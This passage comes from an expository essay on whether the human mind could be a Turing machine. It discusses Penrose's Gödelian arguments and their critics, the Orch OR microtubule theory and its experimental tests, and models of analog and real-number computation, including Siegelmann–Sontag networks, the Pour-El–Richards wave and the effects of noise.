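| The mind knows that some Turing machine has the same output | Yes (Carlson) |
| The mind knows, of one particular Turing machine, that it has the same output | No (Reinhardt) |

The last two rows are easy to confuse. Someone can know that a lottery has a winning ticket without knowing which ticket it is. Similarly, a mind could know that it is a Turing machine without being able to prove which one. These results show that nobody can use these assumptions to refute the claim that the mind is a Turing machine, but they don't show that the claim is true. Koellner finds no further assumption in what Lucas or the early Penrose wrote.

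By 1994 Penrose had concluded, more cautiously, that mathematicians do not find truths by using an algorithm they can know to be sound. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, accepts this but denies that it threatens artificial intelligence, because our reasoning might follow a sound algorithm whose soundness we cannot establish. Penrose answers that such an algorithm would have to contain rules that we find dubious, since we could check all its axioms and rules if they were acceptable to us. But this assumes that the algorithm comes as a list of axioms and rules. It might instead be a simulation of a whole brain that processes a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no". One can translate such a program into axioms and rules, but they may be as complicated as the brain, and nobody would expect to see at a glance that they never lead to error.

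Neuroscientists might still discover which algorithm the brain uses. According to Chalmers, that would create no paradox, because they would be using observations of the brain, and Gödel's theorem limits only what the system can prove from its own resources.

Penrose doubts that natural selection could have produced an algorithm like this. It would have to handle questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and being able to answer those made no difference to whether our ancestors survived. He concludes that selection must have favoured a general capacity, "understanding", that later turned out to work for mathematics. But a defender of computation can say the same about a general-purpose learning algorithm. Penrose's objection counts against an algorithm that evolved specifically for advanced mathematics, which few people believe exists.

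Another reply is that human reasoning isn't sound. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) traces objections to the argument back to Turing in 1950, and says a core objection is that people cannot be certain their reasoning is sound. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct their mistakes and that the argument concerns what they could see in principle. Chalmers is willing to grant this. If error were the only flaw in the argument, an unsound machine could match our arithmetic but a sound one never could, which would be very odd.

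Some people who doubt that the mind is computational also reject Penrose's argument. The logician Feferman finds a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, because mathematicians reach proofs by insight and trial and error, not by searching mechanically through all possible proofs. In his review of *Shadows of the Mind*, he corrects a series of technical slips that he thinks do not by themselves defeat Penrose's argument, but he concludes that the Gödelian argument adds nothing to the case against mechanical minds.

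### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a subtler argument that most reviewers overlooked. It doesn't require anyone to inspect *F* and find it sound. In outline, a mathematician reasons as follows:

1. Suppose that I am *F*, meaning that *F* captures all the mathematical reasoning available to me.
2. My reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound. If I am *F*, then *F*′, which is *F* together with the statement "I am *F*", is sound as well.
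3. So the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true.
4. *F*′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just derived it from the supposition that I am *F*, which is exactly the kind of reasoning that *F*′ was meant to capture.
6. So I am not *F*, whichever formal system *F* may be.

Chalmers thinks this argument is much better than the older one and sees no quick refutation. His reply, which grew out of discussions with Daryl McCullough, is that the contradiction comes from the belief that one's own reasoning is sound and has nothing to do with computation. For any reasoner that can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and keep track of its own beliefs, the diagonal method gives a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "I do not believe *S*". The reasoner can work out that believing *S* would lead it into contradiction. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe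 *S*. That conclusion is equivalent to *S*, so the reasoner now believes *S* and has contradicted itself.

This derivation does not assume that the reasoner is a computer. A mind with an oracle, or an immaterial soul, would reach the same contradiction if it were certain of its own consistency. Since we can reach a contradiction without supposing that we are machines, the one in Penrose's argument gives us no reason to reject that supposition. We should instead accept that, even if we are sound, we cannot know it beyond all doubt.

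Penrose replies that self-trust leads to paradox only if it covers every kind of statement. A system that announces only whether particular computations run for ever, and is always right, can privately believe in its own reliability without contradiction, because the paradoxical sentence is not of the kind it announces. This shows that a restricted form of self-trust can be coherent, but not that the six steps are valid, since they also use claims about what the reasoner is and what it can know, and those claims need their own rules to prevent paradox.

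Logicians have since tried to supply the rules. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, formulates the argument in a system in which a sentence may refer to its own truth and provability. In that system the argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* describes a theory in which Penrose's strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature the paper itself calls pathological. So the second argument may work under some unusual rules for truth, but nobody has given an independent reason to adopt them.

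*Provability of Consistency* (2026) raises a different objection to the argument. It contends that Gödel's consistency sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that Peano arithmetic can verify in a different sense that none of its actual derivations ends in contradiction. If that is the right way to understand consistency, machines don't have the limitation that Lucas described. But Penrose could answer that Gödel's sentence is still true, that mathematicians accept it, and that Peano arithmetic still cannot prove it. The objection about knowing our own soundness is stronger because it doesn't depend on how we define consistency.

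The mathematical proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 are evidence against the practical prediction that computers without understanding would be poor at research mathematics. The blogger ejhong discusses one of these proofs in *The Erdos Unit Distance Problem and Penrose "Understanding"*, in connection with Penrose's idea that mathematics needs understanding. The proofs cannot refute Penrose's argument in principle, because a Turing machine that searched long enough could always have found any proof that follows from fixed axioms. Klainerman (2026) observes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that AI makes this search more effective, but that there is still no procedure guaranteed to settle every problem. This limit supports Penrose's argument only if people have a procedure that escapes it.

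### From mathematicians to physics

If the Gödelian argument worked, it would apply to an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and memory and no uncorrected errors. Real brains are finite and make mistakes, so a conclusion about their physics needs a further premise connecting them to this ideal. Penrose concedes that it may seem reasonable to think of actual mathematicians as computational even though the ideal they strive for is not, but he asks how they could then recognise and approach that ideal. Computers, however, can approximate uncomputable things. For example, a program that runs other programs for longer and longer gets closer to the full list of those that halt, although no program can complete the list.

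Maudlin (1995) pointed out in *Between The Motion And The Act* that everything a person ever says or writes is finite, so some program could produce it. The same problem of finite evidence faces any alleged hypercomputer. Penrose's answer was "be reasonable!" Nobody can observe directly that the world is deterministic, he argued, but people call Newtonian physics deterministic because the theory is, and they have tested it in other ways. Penrose expects a future theory to show in the same way that nature is non-computable, but admits he is at a disadvantage because nobody has found it.

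The argument also requires far more of physics than a single uncomputable process. Even an oracle machine has a halting problem it cannot solve, so the Gödelian reasoning applies to oracle machines too. Penrose accepts that the missing theory must go beyond oracle machines, beyond machines with stronger oracles, and so on through a very long series. An argument that rules out nearly every mechanism anyone can define, computable or not, has probably gone wrong somewhere other than in its assumption about computation, although one could instead conclude that understanding is extremely mysterious. Chalmers's diagnosis, that the mistake is to assume we can be certain of our own soundness, explains why the argument rules out so much.

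### Collapse, gravity and microtubules

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition of two states, such as being here and being there. Under the Schrödinger equation, superpositions change smoothly and deterministically. But a measurement gives only one of the possible results, with a probability that the theory predicts. Physicists disagree about what happens at that point. Penrose thinks the superposition collapses to one state in a real physical event that needs no observer, which he calls objective reduction.

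Gravity comes in because, in general relativity, mass curves spacetime. An object in a superposition of two positions would put spacetime into a superposition of two shapes. Penrose proposes that this is unstable and lasts for an average time of roughly

τ ≈ ħ / E_G,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. The more mass there is and the further apart its two positions are, up to a point, the larger E_G becomes and the sooner the collapse comes. A single electron could stay in superposition for an immense time, while a cat would collapse almost at once.

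Penrose developed the biological side with Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist. Their theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), concerns microtubules, hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres across that help give cells their shape and act as tracks for transport. A protein called tubulin forms their walls. In this theory, many tubulins enter a shared superposition of different states and collapse together when they reach the threshold, and each collapse is a moment of experience. The reduction is "orchestrated" because signals at synapses and other proteins tune the process beforehand.

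For a collapse every 25 milliseconds, which would match the 40-per-second brain rhythm that some researchers associate with consciousness, the formula requires

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) / 0.025 ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ joules.

In 1996 Hameroff and Penrose estimated that about a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second, which implies about 2.1 × 10⁻⁴³ joules for each tubulin. At that energy per tubulin, a collapse after 25 milliseconds would require about 20 billion tubulins. If a neuron contains a billion tubulins, 20 billion is all the tubulin in twenty neurons, or a thousandth of the tubulin in twenty thousand.

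The formula for when the collapse happens is computable. Penrose places the non-computability in *which* of the superposed states remains after it. That outcome could then change the strength of synapses across thousands of neurons. But the physicist Lajos Diósi had already published a very similar model of gravitational collapse in which the outcome is purely random. Penrose sees no essential conflict between the two models and describes the reasons for expecting non-computable choices as "far from conclusive".

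The theory also has to explain why a collapse should feel like anything. Penrose doubts that running a computation could produce experience, since all the processing might go on without experience. Chalmers points out that the same doubt applies to quantum processes in microtubules. Penrose agrees that the correct physics would not solve the mystery on its own, but hopes it would change the questions we ask.

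### The evidence for quantum processes in neurons

The most serious physical objection is decoherence. A superposition that interacts with its surroundings stops behaving like one long before gravity could have any effect, and the inside of a cell is warm and crowded with moving molecules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing would lose coherence in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, mainly because of collisions and electrical interactions involving its ions. He calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds for an excitation travelling along a microtubule. Orch OR needs coherence to last more than a hundred billion times longer than that.

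Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszyński replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong model. In Orch OR, the two states of a protein are separated by much less than the distance Tegmark assumed. With this and other corrections, the same method gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They suggested that ordered water and layers of charged particles around microtubules could extend this up to a thousandfold, to between 10 and 100 milliseconds. The corrections are reasonable if one accepts their version of the theory, but the corrected time is still at least 250 times shorter than 25 milliseconds, and the shielding that would make up the difference was hypothetical.

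Laura McKemmish and colleagues challenged the biology in 2009, arguing that tubulin cannot switch back and forth between shapes as the original theory required. Hameroff and Penrose have since given the main role to the behaviour of electrons inside tubulin. This avoids the objection, but it also means that evidence about tubulin's shape no longer counts strongly for or against the theory.

Gravitational collapse itself is easier to test. In Diósi's version, collapse constantly gives particles tiny random kicks, which make charged particles emit radiation. Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector deep under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, where rock blocks most cosmic rays. The predicted amount of radiation is inversely proportional to the cube of the length over which the model spreads the mass of each atomic nucleus. The simplest version sets this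 length at about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, but the results, published in 2021, put it at no less than 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. The simplest version therefore predicts over a thousand times more radiation than the experiment's upper limit.

That rules out the simplest form of Diósi's model. It doesn't rule out Penrose's proposal, which gives a collapse time but no detailed account of how collapse unfolds, and so need not predict any radiation. In 2022 some of the same physicists, including Diósi, applied the result to Orch OR and found its simplest versions highly implausible. A version that predicts no radiation could survive, but it would need a different test.

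Supporters most often cite evidence from anaesthesia. In 2024 a group led by Michael Wiest gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then had them breathe 4% isoflurane, a common anaesthetic. With epothilone B, the rats took on average 69 seconds longer to lose the reflex that makes them turn upright when placed on their backs, a large effect of about 1.9 standard deviations. This supports the idea that isoflurane works partly through microtubules. But the experiment did not measure a quantum state, and the drug could have delayed anaesthesia through ordinary cell biology, because microtubules also carry materials to synapses and affect how neurons signal.

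There are more direct physical measurements. In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues found that energy from ultraviolet light travelled about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules, further than they had expected, and that anaesthetics reduced the distance. In 2024 another group reported signs that networks of the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules emit light collectively, which is a quantum effect. These results weaken the claim that quantum effects cannot matter in warm proteins. However, the excitations last nanoseconds, not milliseconds, and both groups studied extracted proteins rather than working neurons.

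In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that the anaesthetic and optical results together support a quantum basis for consciousness in microtubules. Each result makes one part of that account a little more plausible. But none of them shows a superposition of billions of tubulins, a collapse at the predicted time or a connection between collapse and experience, all of which Orch OR requires.

### Quantum does not mean uncomputable

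The best possible experimental result would have been to find billions of tubulins in superposition, collapsing after exactly 25 milliseconds whenever a person was conscious. That would have been astonishing evidence for a quantum theory of consciousness, but almost no evidence about whether a Turing machine could simulate a brain.

A Turing machine can calculate the probabilities that ordinary quantum mechanics gives for the possible results, although the calculation may take impractically long. Which result then occurs is, on the usual view, a matter of chance, and randomness is different from the ability to compute an uncomputable function. A brain that ran on quantum mechanics might be hard to simulate and impossible to predict without being a hypercomputer. Penrose knows that existing quantum mechanics inside neurons would not be enough, which is why his theory needs a new physical law.

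It is hard to say what would count as evidence for that law. If outcomes matched the usual quantum probabilities in every test, experimenters could not distinguish them from chance. If outcomes departed from those probabilities, that would be a discovery, but a computable rule might still explain the pattern. Only a well-tested theory that implied non-computability could support Penrose's claim, and no such theory exists.

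Campero and colleagues classify the Gödelian objection to digital consciousness as a claim about which functions a mind can compute, and quantum objections as claims about what a mind is physically made of. One can accept either without the other. For example, someone who holds that consciousness needs real quantum collapse would reject computational functionalism, but could still accept that a Turing machine can simulate everything a brain does.

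## Computing with exact real numbers

Penrose needs a law of physics that nobody has found, but something uncomputable might also get into a brain through more familiar physics. Textbooks describe a voltage, a chemical concentration or the strength of a synapse by a real number, which has infinitely many digits after the decimal point. A digital computer can store only finitely many of them. If the rest affect what a brain does, a digital simulation leaves out their effects.

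### Most real numbers have no program

A real number is computable if some Turing machine can approximate it to any accuracy requested. Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, give the standard definition. The number *x* is computable if there is a Turing machine *M* that, for every whole number *n*, outputs a fraction *M*(*n*) with

|*x* − *M*(*n*)| ≤ 2⁻ⁿ.

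All fractions are computable, and so are √2, π and *e*. Their digits go on forever, but a short program can produce as many as needed.

Almost all real numbers have no such program. We can list all Turing machines, so we can also list the computable numbers as *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on. Given any small length, such as a millionth, we can cover *x*₁ with an interval half that long, *x*₂ with one a quarter that long, and so on, halving each time. These intervals cover every computable number, and their lengths add up to a millionth. The same argument works for any smaller length, so the computable numbers take up no length. A point chosen at random between 0 and 1 is therefore uncomputable with probability 1.

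No measurement could reveal whether a physical quantity has a computable value, because there are fractions as close as you like to any real number. A voltage measured to twelve digits could be computable or uncomputable.

Even for computable numbers, Boche, Fono and Kutyniok (2022) point out in *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* that no algorithm can decide for every pair whether the two are equal. For any program, we can define a number whose *n*th binary digit is 1 if the program stops at exactly step *n*, and 0 otherwise. This number is computable, since we can find its *n*th digit by running the program for *n* steps. It equals zero exactly when the program never stops, so a general test for equality would solve the halting problem. If we already know that two numbers differ, we can find the larger one by computing more digits of each until they separate.

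### Two ways to compute with a continuum

In 1989 Lenore Blum, Michael Shub and Stephen Smale described a machine that treats a real number as a single unit. This Blum–Shub–Smale (BSS) machine can store any real number, do arithmetic with it, and test whether it is less than, greater than or equal to another (Boche, Fono and Kutyniok, *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, 2022). *Correspondences in computational and dynamical complexity II* (2026) compares it to an ordinary computer whose registers hold arbitrary real numbers and which takes one step for each basic operation, however many digits the numbers have.

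Computable analysis instead uses an ordinary Turing machine, which never holds a whole real number. The machine receives better and better approximations to *x* and has to produce better and better approximations to *f*(*x*). To give ten correct digits of the output, it might need twelve digits of the input. Since it has to produce each approximation after reading only finitely many digits, it cannot compute a function whose value jumps at a point. However many digits of *x* it has read, *x* might still lie on either side of the jump.

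Neither model is simply stronger than the other.

| Task | BSS machine | Computable analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether *x* = 0 | Yes, in one step | No |
| Find √*x* for any positive *x* | Not exactly | Yes, to any accuracy |
| Find *e*ˣ | Not exactly | Yes, to any accuracy |

A BSS machine fails at the last two tasks because finitely many additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons cannot produce those functions exactly. The function *e*ˣ solves the equation *y*′ = *y*, which describes simple growth. *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability* (2022) states more generally that BSS machines are too weak to solve even very simple differential equations exactly.

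Computable analysis is the better model of physical devices, because no instrument can tell whether a voltage is exactly zero. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag designed a different model of analog computation for a similar reason. In *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994), they say it is unreasonable to assume that a physical device can clearly distinguish two arbitrarily close values. Their model excludes exact comparisons but still uses exact real numbers.

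### A neural network with an uncomputable weight

A Siegelmann–Sontag network has a fixed number of units, which all update at the same moment. Each unit multiplies the current values of the other units, and any outside inputs, by fixed numbers called weights. It adds up the results and a constant, and then applies the function σ:

- σ(*s*) = 0 if *s* is below 0;
- σ(*s*) = *s* if *s* is between 0 and 1;
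- σ(*s*) = 1 if *s* is above 1.

The network's inputs and outputs are strings of 0s and 1s, but inside it the units can take any value from 0 to 1.

The weights of such a network determine what it can compute. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), networks with whole-number weights are essentially equivalent to finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Networks whose weights are fractions can imitate any Turing machine step by step, because the digits of a unit's value can serve as the tape. In *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1991) showed that fewer than 100,000 units are enough for a universal machine.

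With arbitrary real weights, the networks can solve problems that no Turing machine can. In polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length), they solve exactly the yes-or-no problems in the class P/poly. These are the problems that a Turing machine could solve in polynomial time if it also received advice, a string of symbols that depends only on the input's length and whose own length is polynomial in the input's length. The advice need not be computable, so P/poly includes some uncomputable problems. For example, the advice for inputs of length *n* could record whether the *n*th program halts. In exponential time, the networks can solve every yes-or-no problem about finite strings.

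One irrational weight is enough for all this, but its digits must be ones that a Turing machine cannot compute. A weight of √2, for example, would add nothing. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) describes a more exact result, that a network's power depends on how far one can compress the digits of its weights into a shorter program.

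A weight's digits could list the answers to every halting question, like those of the electric charge that Copeland and Proudfoot imagined, and a network could read them off. Number every pair of a program and an input, and let *d*ₖ be 3 if the *k*th program halts on its input and 1 if it does not. Use these as the digits of a single weight in base 4:

*w* = *d*₁/4 + *d*₂/4² + *d*₃/4³ + …

The network starts with *x* = *w* and repeats two operations:

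1. answer = σ(4*x* − 2)
2. new *x* = σ(4*x* − 2 × answer − 1)

Multiplying *x* by 4 moves its first digit in front of the point, so 4*x* is that digit plus a remainder between 1/3 and 1. If the digit is 1, then 4*x* − 2 is at most 0, and σ turns it into 0, meaning "never halts". If the digit is 3, then 4*x* − 2 is at least 4/3, and σ turns it into 1, meaning "halts". The second operation subtracts the digit and leaves the remainder, which begins with the next answer. (Another unit has to hold *x* while the first operation takes place.)

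Suppose the answers alternated between "halts" and "never halts". Then *w* would be 0.313131… in base 4, which is 13/15. The first operation gives σ(22/15) = 1, and the second leaves 7/15. In the next round, the first gives σ(−2/15) = 0, and the second returns *x* to 13/15. The actual answers follow no computable pattern, so the actual *w* is an uncomputable number, but the same units would read it the same way.

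The digits 1 and 3 leave a gap, because any *x* that starts with 1 is at most 1/2 and any *x* that starts with 3 is at least 5/6. Reading the first digit with σ therefore never requires separating two nearly equal values. Siegelmann and Sontag do something similar with even digits in base 9. The gap lets each reading tolerate small errors, but it doesn't increase how much the later digits contribute to *x*.

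Suppose the weight were the length of a rod, measured in metres. One unit in the 17th digit would be smaller than an atom. One unit in the 58th digit would be 4⁻⁵⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is less than the Planck length of about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. Many physicists expect the ordinary idea of distance to break down around that scale. From the 59th answer on, the difference between "yes" and "no" would also be shorter than the Planck length. A longer rod would hardly help, because even if it stretched across the observable universe, one unit in the 103rd digit would be shorter than the Planck length.

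An ordinary computer can store 58 answers in 58 bits. Davis's complaint that somebody has to put the answers in applies here too. The network also meets the standard of simulation to arbitrary accuracy. Its units respond continuously, so for any finite number of steps and any error bound, one can replace *w* with a fraction that matches it to enough digits. A chaotic network would need more digits for each extra step, but still finitely many. But no single program can work out the right fraction for every number of steps.

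Siegelmann and Sontag accept that fractions would be enough for any finite running time. They defend real weights because they can model quantities such as resistance or friction, whose true values nobody can measure but which affect a system's long-term behaviour. Siegelmann's *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* (2003) applies this approach to the brain and presents a natural model of neural computing that goes beyond Turing machines. But brains run for only a finite time, so if a theory required exact real weights for consciousness, whether someone was conscious would depend on digits too small to make any noticeable difference in their lifetime. Noise makes this even harder to believe. The physicist Nicolas Gisin also doubts that physical quantities have infinitely many digits at all.

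### Pour-El and Richards's uncomputable wave

In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found an example that seems to avoid Davis's complaint. Its starting data are computable, and it uses one of the most familiar equations in physics, but the result is uncomputable. The equation describes waves in three dimensions, such as sound:

∂²*u*/∂*t*² = ∂²*u*/∂*x*² + ∂²*u*/∂*y*² + ∂²*u*/∂*z*².

Here *u* is the size of the disturbance at each place and time, in units that make the wave's speed 1. Suppose the disturbance starts at rest, with a size *f*(*r*) that depends only on the distance *r* from a central point. Its size at the centre at time *t* is then

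*f*(*t*) + *t* × *f*′(*t*),

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*. Ripples reach the centre from all directions at once, and this focusing makes the result depend on how steep the starting wave was as well as how high.

A wave can have computable heights and an uncomputable slope. According to *On Measurement and Computation* (2011), Pour-El's construction uses a sum of powers of 2 that encodes an uncomputable set. A simplified version goes as follows:

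1. Run all programs in parallel and record the number of each one when it halts. Call these numbers *a*(0), *a*(1), *a*(2) and so on. A Turing machine can do this, although it never completes the list.
2. For distances near *r* = 1, let *f*(*r*) be the sum of infinitely many ripples, where ripple *i* is 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁱ⁾ × sin(2ⁱ(*r* − 1)) / 2ⁱ. Further away, let *f* fade smoothly to zero.
3. Ripple *i* is never higher than 2⁻ⁱ, so adding up the ripples as far as *i* = *n* gives *f* to within 2⁻ⁿ. The starting heights are therefore computable.
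4. At *r* = 1 every ripple has height zero, but ripple *i* has slope 2⁻ᵃ⁽ⁱ⁾. The total slope there is 2⁻ᵃ⁽⁰⁾ + 2⁻ᵃ⁽¹⁾ + 2⁻ᵃ⁽²⁾ + …

At time 1, the size of the wave at the centre equals this sum. The sum's *k*th binary digit is 1 if program *k* halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no Turing machine can compute it. The construction works because a ripple can be too low to notice and still be steep. In 1997 Pour-El and Ning Zhong strengthened the result by finding computable starting data for which the solution is not computable near any point.

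### What counts as knowing the wave?

Klaus Weihrauch and Zhong replied in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable* and a longer paper in 2002. They argued that whether a Turing machine can compute the later wave depends on what information it receives about the earlier one. Pour-El and Richards assumed that the machine receives the heights. If it also receives the slopes to any accuracy it requests, it can compute the later heights. On this view, the starting wave in the simplified example is not computable, because its slope at *r* = 1 is already an uncomputable number.

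A Turing machine can also compute the later wave without the slopes if we measure both the earlier and the later wave by averages over regions instead of at exact points. A general theorem that Pour-El and Richards had proved explains why. Roughly, a linear process turns computable data into computable results if small changes in the data produce only proportionately small changes in the results. Whether a change is small depends on how we measure it. For example, adding a low, steep ripple to a wave changes its heights very little but its slopes a lot.

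nLab's *computable physics*, a page on a wiki for mathematics and physics, says that the wave would violate the Church–Turing thesis only if Pour-El and Richards's notion of computability were the right one for physics. There are good reasons to think it isn't. A microphone has a certain size and responds to an average over its surface, not to the pressure at a single point. The energy of a wave depends on its slopes, so anyone who prepares a wave with a known energy already has some control over them.

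### Could an analog computer produce the answer?

People sometimes take the result to mean that an analog computer, which represents numbers with physical quantities such as voltages, could compute something a digital computer can't. You would set up the starting wave, wait, and measure the centre. Weihrauch (2000), in *non-computable waves*, asked a mailing list of logicians whether the theorem could be used to design a "wave computer" that beats the Turing machine.

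Building the simplified example would require making infinitely many ripples, each about half as long as the one before. If the unit of distance is a metre and the wave is sound in air, the ripples are about 50 nanometres long by *i* = 27. That is shorter than the average distance an air molecule travels between collisions, so the wave equation no longer describes how the air moves.

If the builder stops after finitely many ripples, the size at the centre is a sum of finitely many powers of 2, which a laptop could compute. That sum may also be far from the intended value, because the next ripple could belong to a program with a low number that takes a very long time to halt. The builder has no way to calculate how many ripples would be enough. The theorem is about the solutions of an equation and does not show how to build a device that finds them.

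The mathematics of analog computers supports this conclusion. In 1941 Claude Shannon described an idealised analog computer made of units that add, multiply and integrate (add up a changing quantity over time). A section by Olivier Bournez in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) explains that what such a machine can compute depends on how we define computing. If its output has to equal *f*(*t*) at time *t*, it cannot compute some ordinary functions. If the output only has to get ever closer to the right value, the machine can compute, on any bounded range, exactly the functions that a Turing machine can. It needs no uncomputable constants for this, since fractions are enough to imitate any Turing machine.

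Ulmann and colleagues attribute the extra power of the neural networks with real weights and the uncomputable wave to unphysical assumptions of unlimited precision and no noise. Being analog therefore does not make a computer a hypercomputer, even though analog computers differ from digital ones in more than accuracy.

### Problems that exact arithmetic would solve

Since 2022 Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono, Gitta Kutyniok and colleagues have studied practical problems that a BSS machine could solve and a Turing machine could not. One example is reconstructing a medical image from fewer measurements than there are unknowns, which leaves many images that fit the data. A standard method, basis pursuit, takes the images that fit the measurements closely enough and chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

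Boche and colleagues proved that no algorithm on a digital computer can come within 1/4 of a correct solution for every basis-pursuit problem of a given size, if the permitted misfit is small. For another common method, the lasso, the limit is 1/8. For example, in a basis-pursuit problem with two unknowns and one measurement, suppose we want the *x*₁ and *x*₂ that minimize |*x*₁| + |*x*₂| while keeping *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂ within 0.2 of 1, where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are both very close to 1. If *a*₁ is slightly larger, the solution is about (0.8, 0). If *a*₂ is slightly larger, it is about (0, 0.8). These solutions are more than 1.1 apart, so no output is within 1/4 of both. A Turing machine works only with approximations to *a*₁ and *a*₂, which may never be enough to determine which is larger.

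A BSS machine compares the two numbers exactly and chooses the right solution. In *Inverse Problems are Solvable on Real Number Signal Processing Hardware*, Boche and colleagues proved that one BSS program can solve every such problem of a given size if it involves only real numbers. Problems with complex numbers need some reformulation first. The researchers suggest that neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons and can use currents and voltages directly, might one day have a similar advantage. But they say that no device corresponding to a BSS machine exists, and that the BSS model is not suitable for judging existing analog hardware.

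Boche and colleagues acknowledge that the same limits return if a BSS machine receives its inputs as approximations. Every measurement of a physical quantity is an approximation, so a brain or a neuromorphic chip would face these limits too. The failure may also matter little in practice. In the example with two unknowns, (0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8) have almost the same total size, so choosing the wrong one does little harm by the method's own standard.

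*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from this group, also proved that no training algorithm can recover every neural network with real weights from examples of its behaviour, and that sorting real-valued inputs into categories is usually uncomputable. These obstacles disappear if one first rounds the numbers to a fixed grid, as digital computers do. But rounding exact real numbers is itself uncomputable, because a number might lie exactly on the boundary between two grid values, and no finite number of digits would show that it does.

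In their newest result, from April 2026, Fono and colleagues studied how long it takes to solve linear differential equations, which describe many electrical circuits and which Turing machines can solve to any accuracy. They proved that for all but trivial equations of this type, there is some smooth input whose digits are easy to compute, but for which finding the output to *n* digits is as hard as the hardest problems in a class called #P, such as counting all the ways to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Most computer scientists believe that the time needed for such problems grows faster than any power of *n*. The difficulty comes from adding up the input over time, since Harvey Friedman showed in 1984 that finding the area under an easily computed smooth curve can be this hard.

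Fono and colleagues apply the theorem to the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a simple, widely used model in neuroscience. In this model, the voltage across a neuron's membrane rises with the incoming current and leaks away over time, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches a threshold. The voltage follows linear equations until the neuron fires, so by the theorem there is an input current for which computing the voltage to many digits takes a very large amount of computation.

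They note that the proof shows a troublesome input exists but doesn't identify it. In a real simulation, the difficulty might appear only after the neuron has fired, or only at very high accuracy. The neuron remains Turing-simulable in any case, and the theorem makes simulating it impractical only if the simulation needs a great many digits of the voltage.

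## Noise and finite precision in physical systems and brains

A Siegelmann–Sontag network can use the hundredth digit of a weight because its units never make even a tiny error. Brains are not like this. Molecules jostle, ion channels open and close at random, and a synapse that releases transmitter after one nerve impulse may fail to after the next. Random variation of this kind is called noise. If noise keeps changing the third digit of a voltage, it is hard to see how the hundredth could matter. The argument goes like this:

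1. A system can use a digit of a physical quantity only if changing that digit would make a reliable difference to what the system does.
2. Every quantity in a brain varies randomly by some amount.
3. A change much smaller than this variation makes no reliable difference to what the brain does.
4. So a brain can use only finitely many digits of any quantity.
5. A digital computer can store any finite number of digits.
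6. So exact real numbers give a brain no ability that every digital computer must lack.

The philosopher Whit Schonbein used a similar argument against the idea that analog neural networks show minds to be more powerful than Turing machines. According to a summary by Shores (2009), noise makes the less significant bits unreliable and therefore useless for the computation.

Premise 3 needs qualifying because averaging can reveal differences smaller than the noise. If the errors are independent, averaging *n* readings reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so each extra decimal digit takes a hundred times as many readings. A human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses. Averaging across all of them would reduce the noise only by a factor of about 30 million, adding fewer than eight digits, while ordinary software already calculates with about sixteen.

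### What a noisy network can compute

Maass and Orponen (1996) proved a version of this argument for neural networks in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*. They showed that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce analog networks to the power of finite automata, which have fixed memory and recognise only regular languages. For example, a finite automaton can recognise the strings with an even number of 1s, because it needs to store only whether the count so far is odd or even. It cannot recognise the strings made of some 0s followed by equally many 1s, because it would need to store a count that can grow without limit.

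Roughly, the theorem holds because the units' values stay within a limited range and noise blurs values that are close together. The network therefore has only finitely many states that it can reliably distinguish. Noise removes both the advantage of an uncomputable weight and the unlimited tape that a noiseless network could store in the digits of a single unit's value. *On probabilistic analog automata* extends the result to a much wider class of noisy machines. A laptop is also a finite automaton, because its memory is finite, so a noisy analog network has no advantage over it in this respect.

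If the noise never exceeds some small limit, a network can still recognise every regular language. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, has no such limit, because large errors are rare but always possible. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag proved that a network with feedback and Gaussian noise cannot even recognise the strings that begin with 0. For all strings longer than some fixed length, its answer can depend only on the last few symbols. (This is the same Eduardo Sontag who helped to design the networks with exact real weights.)

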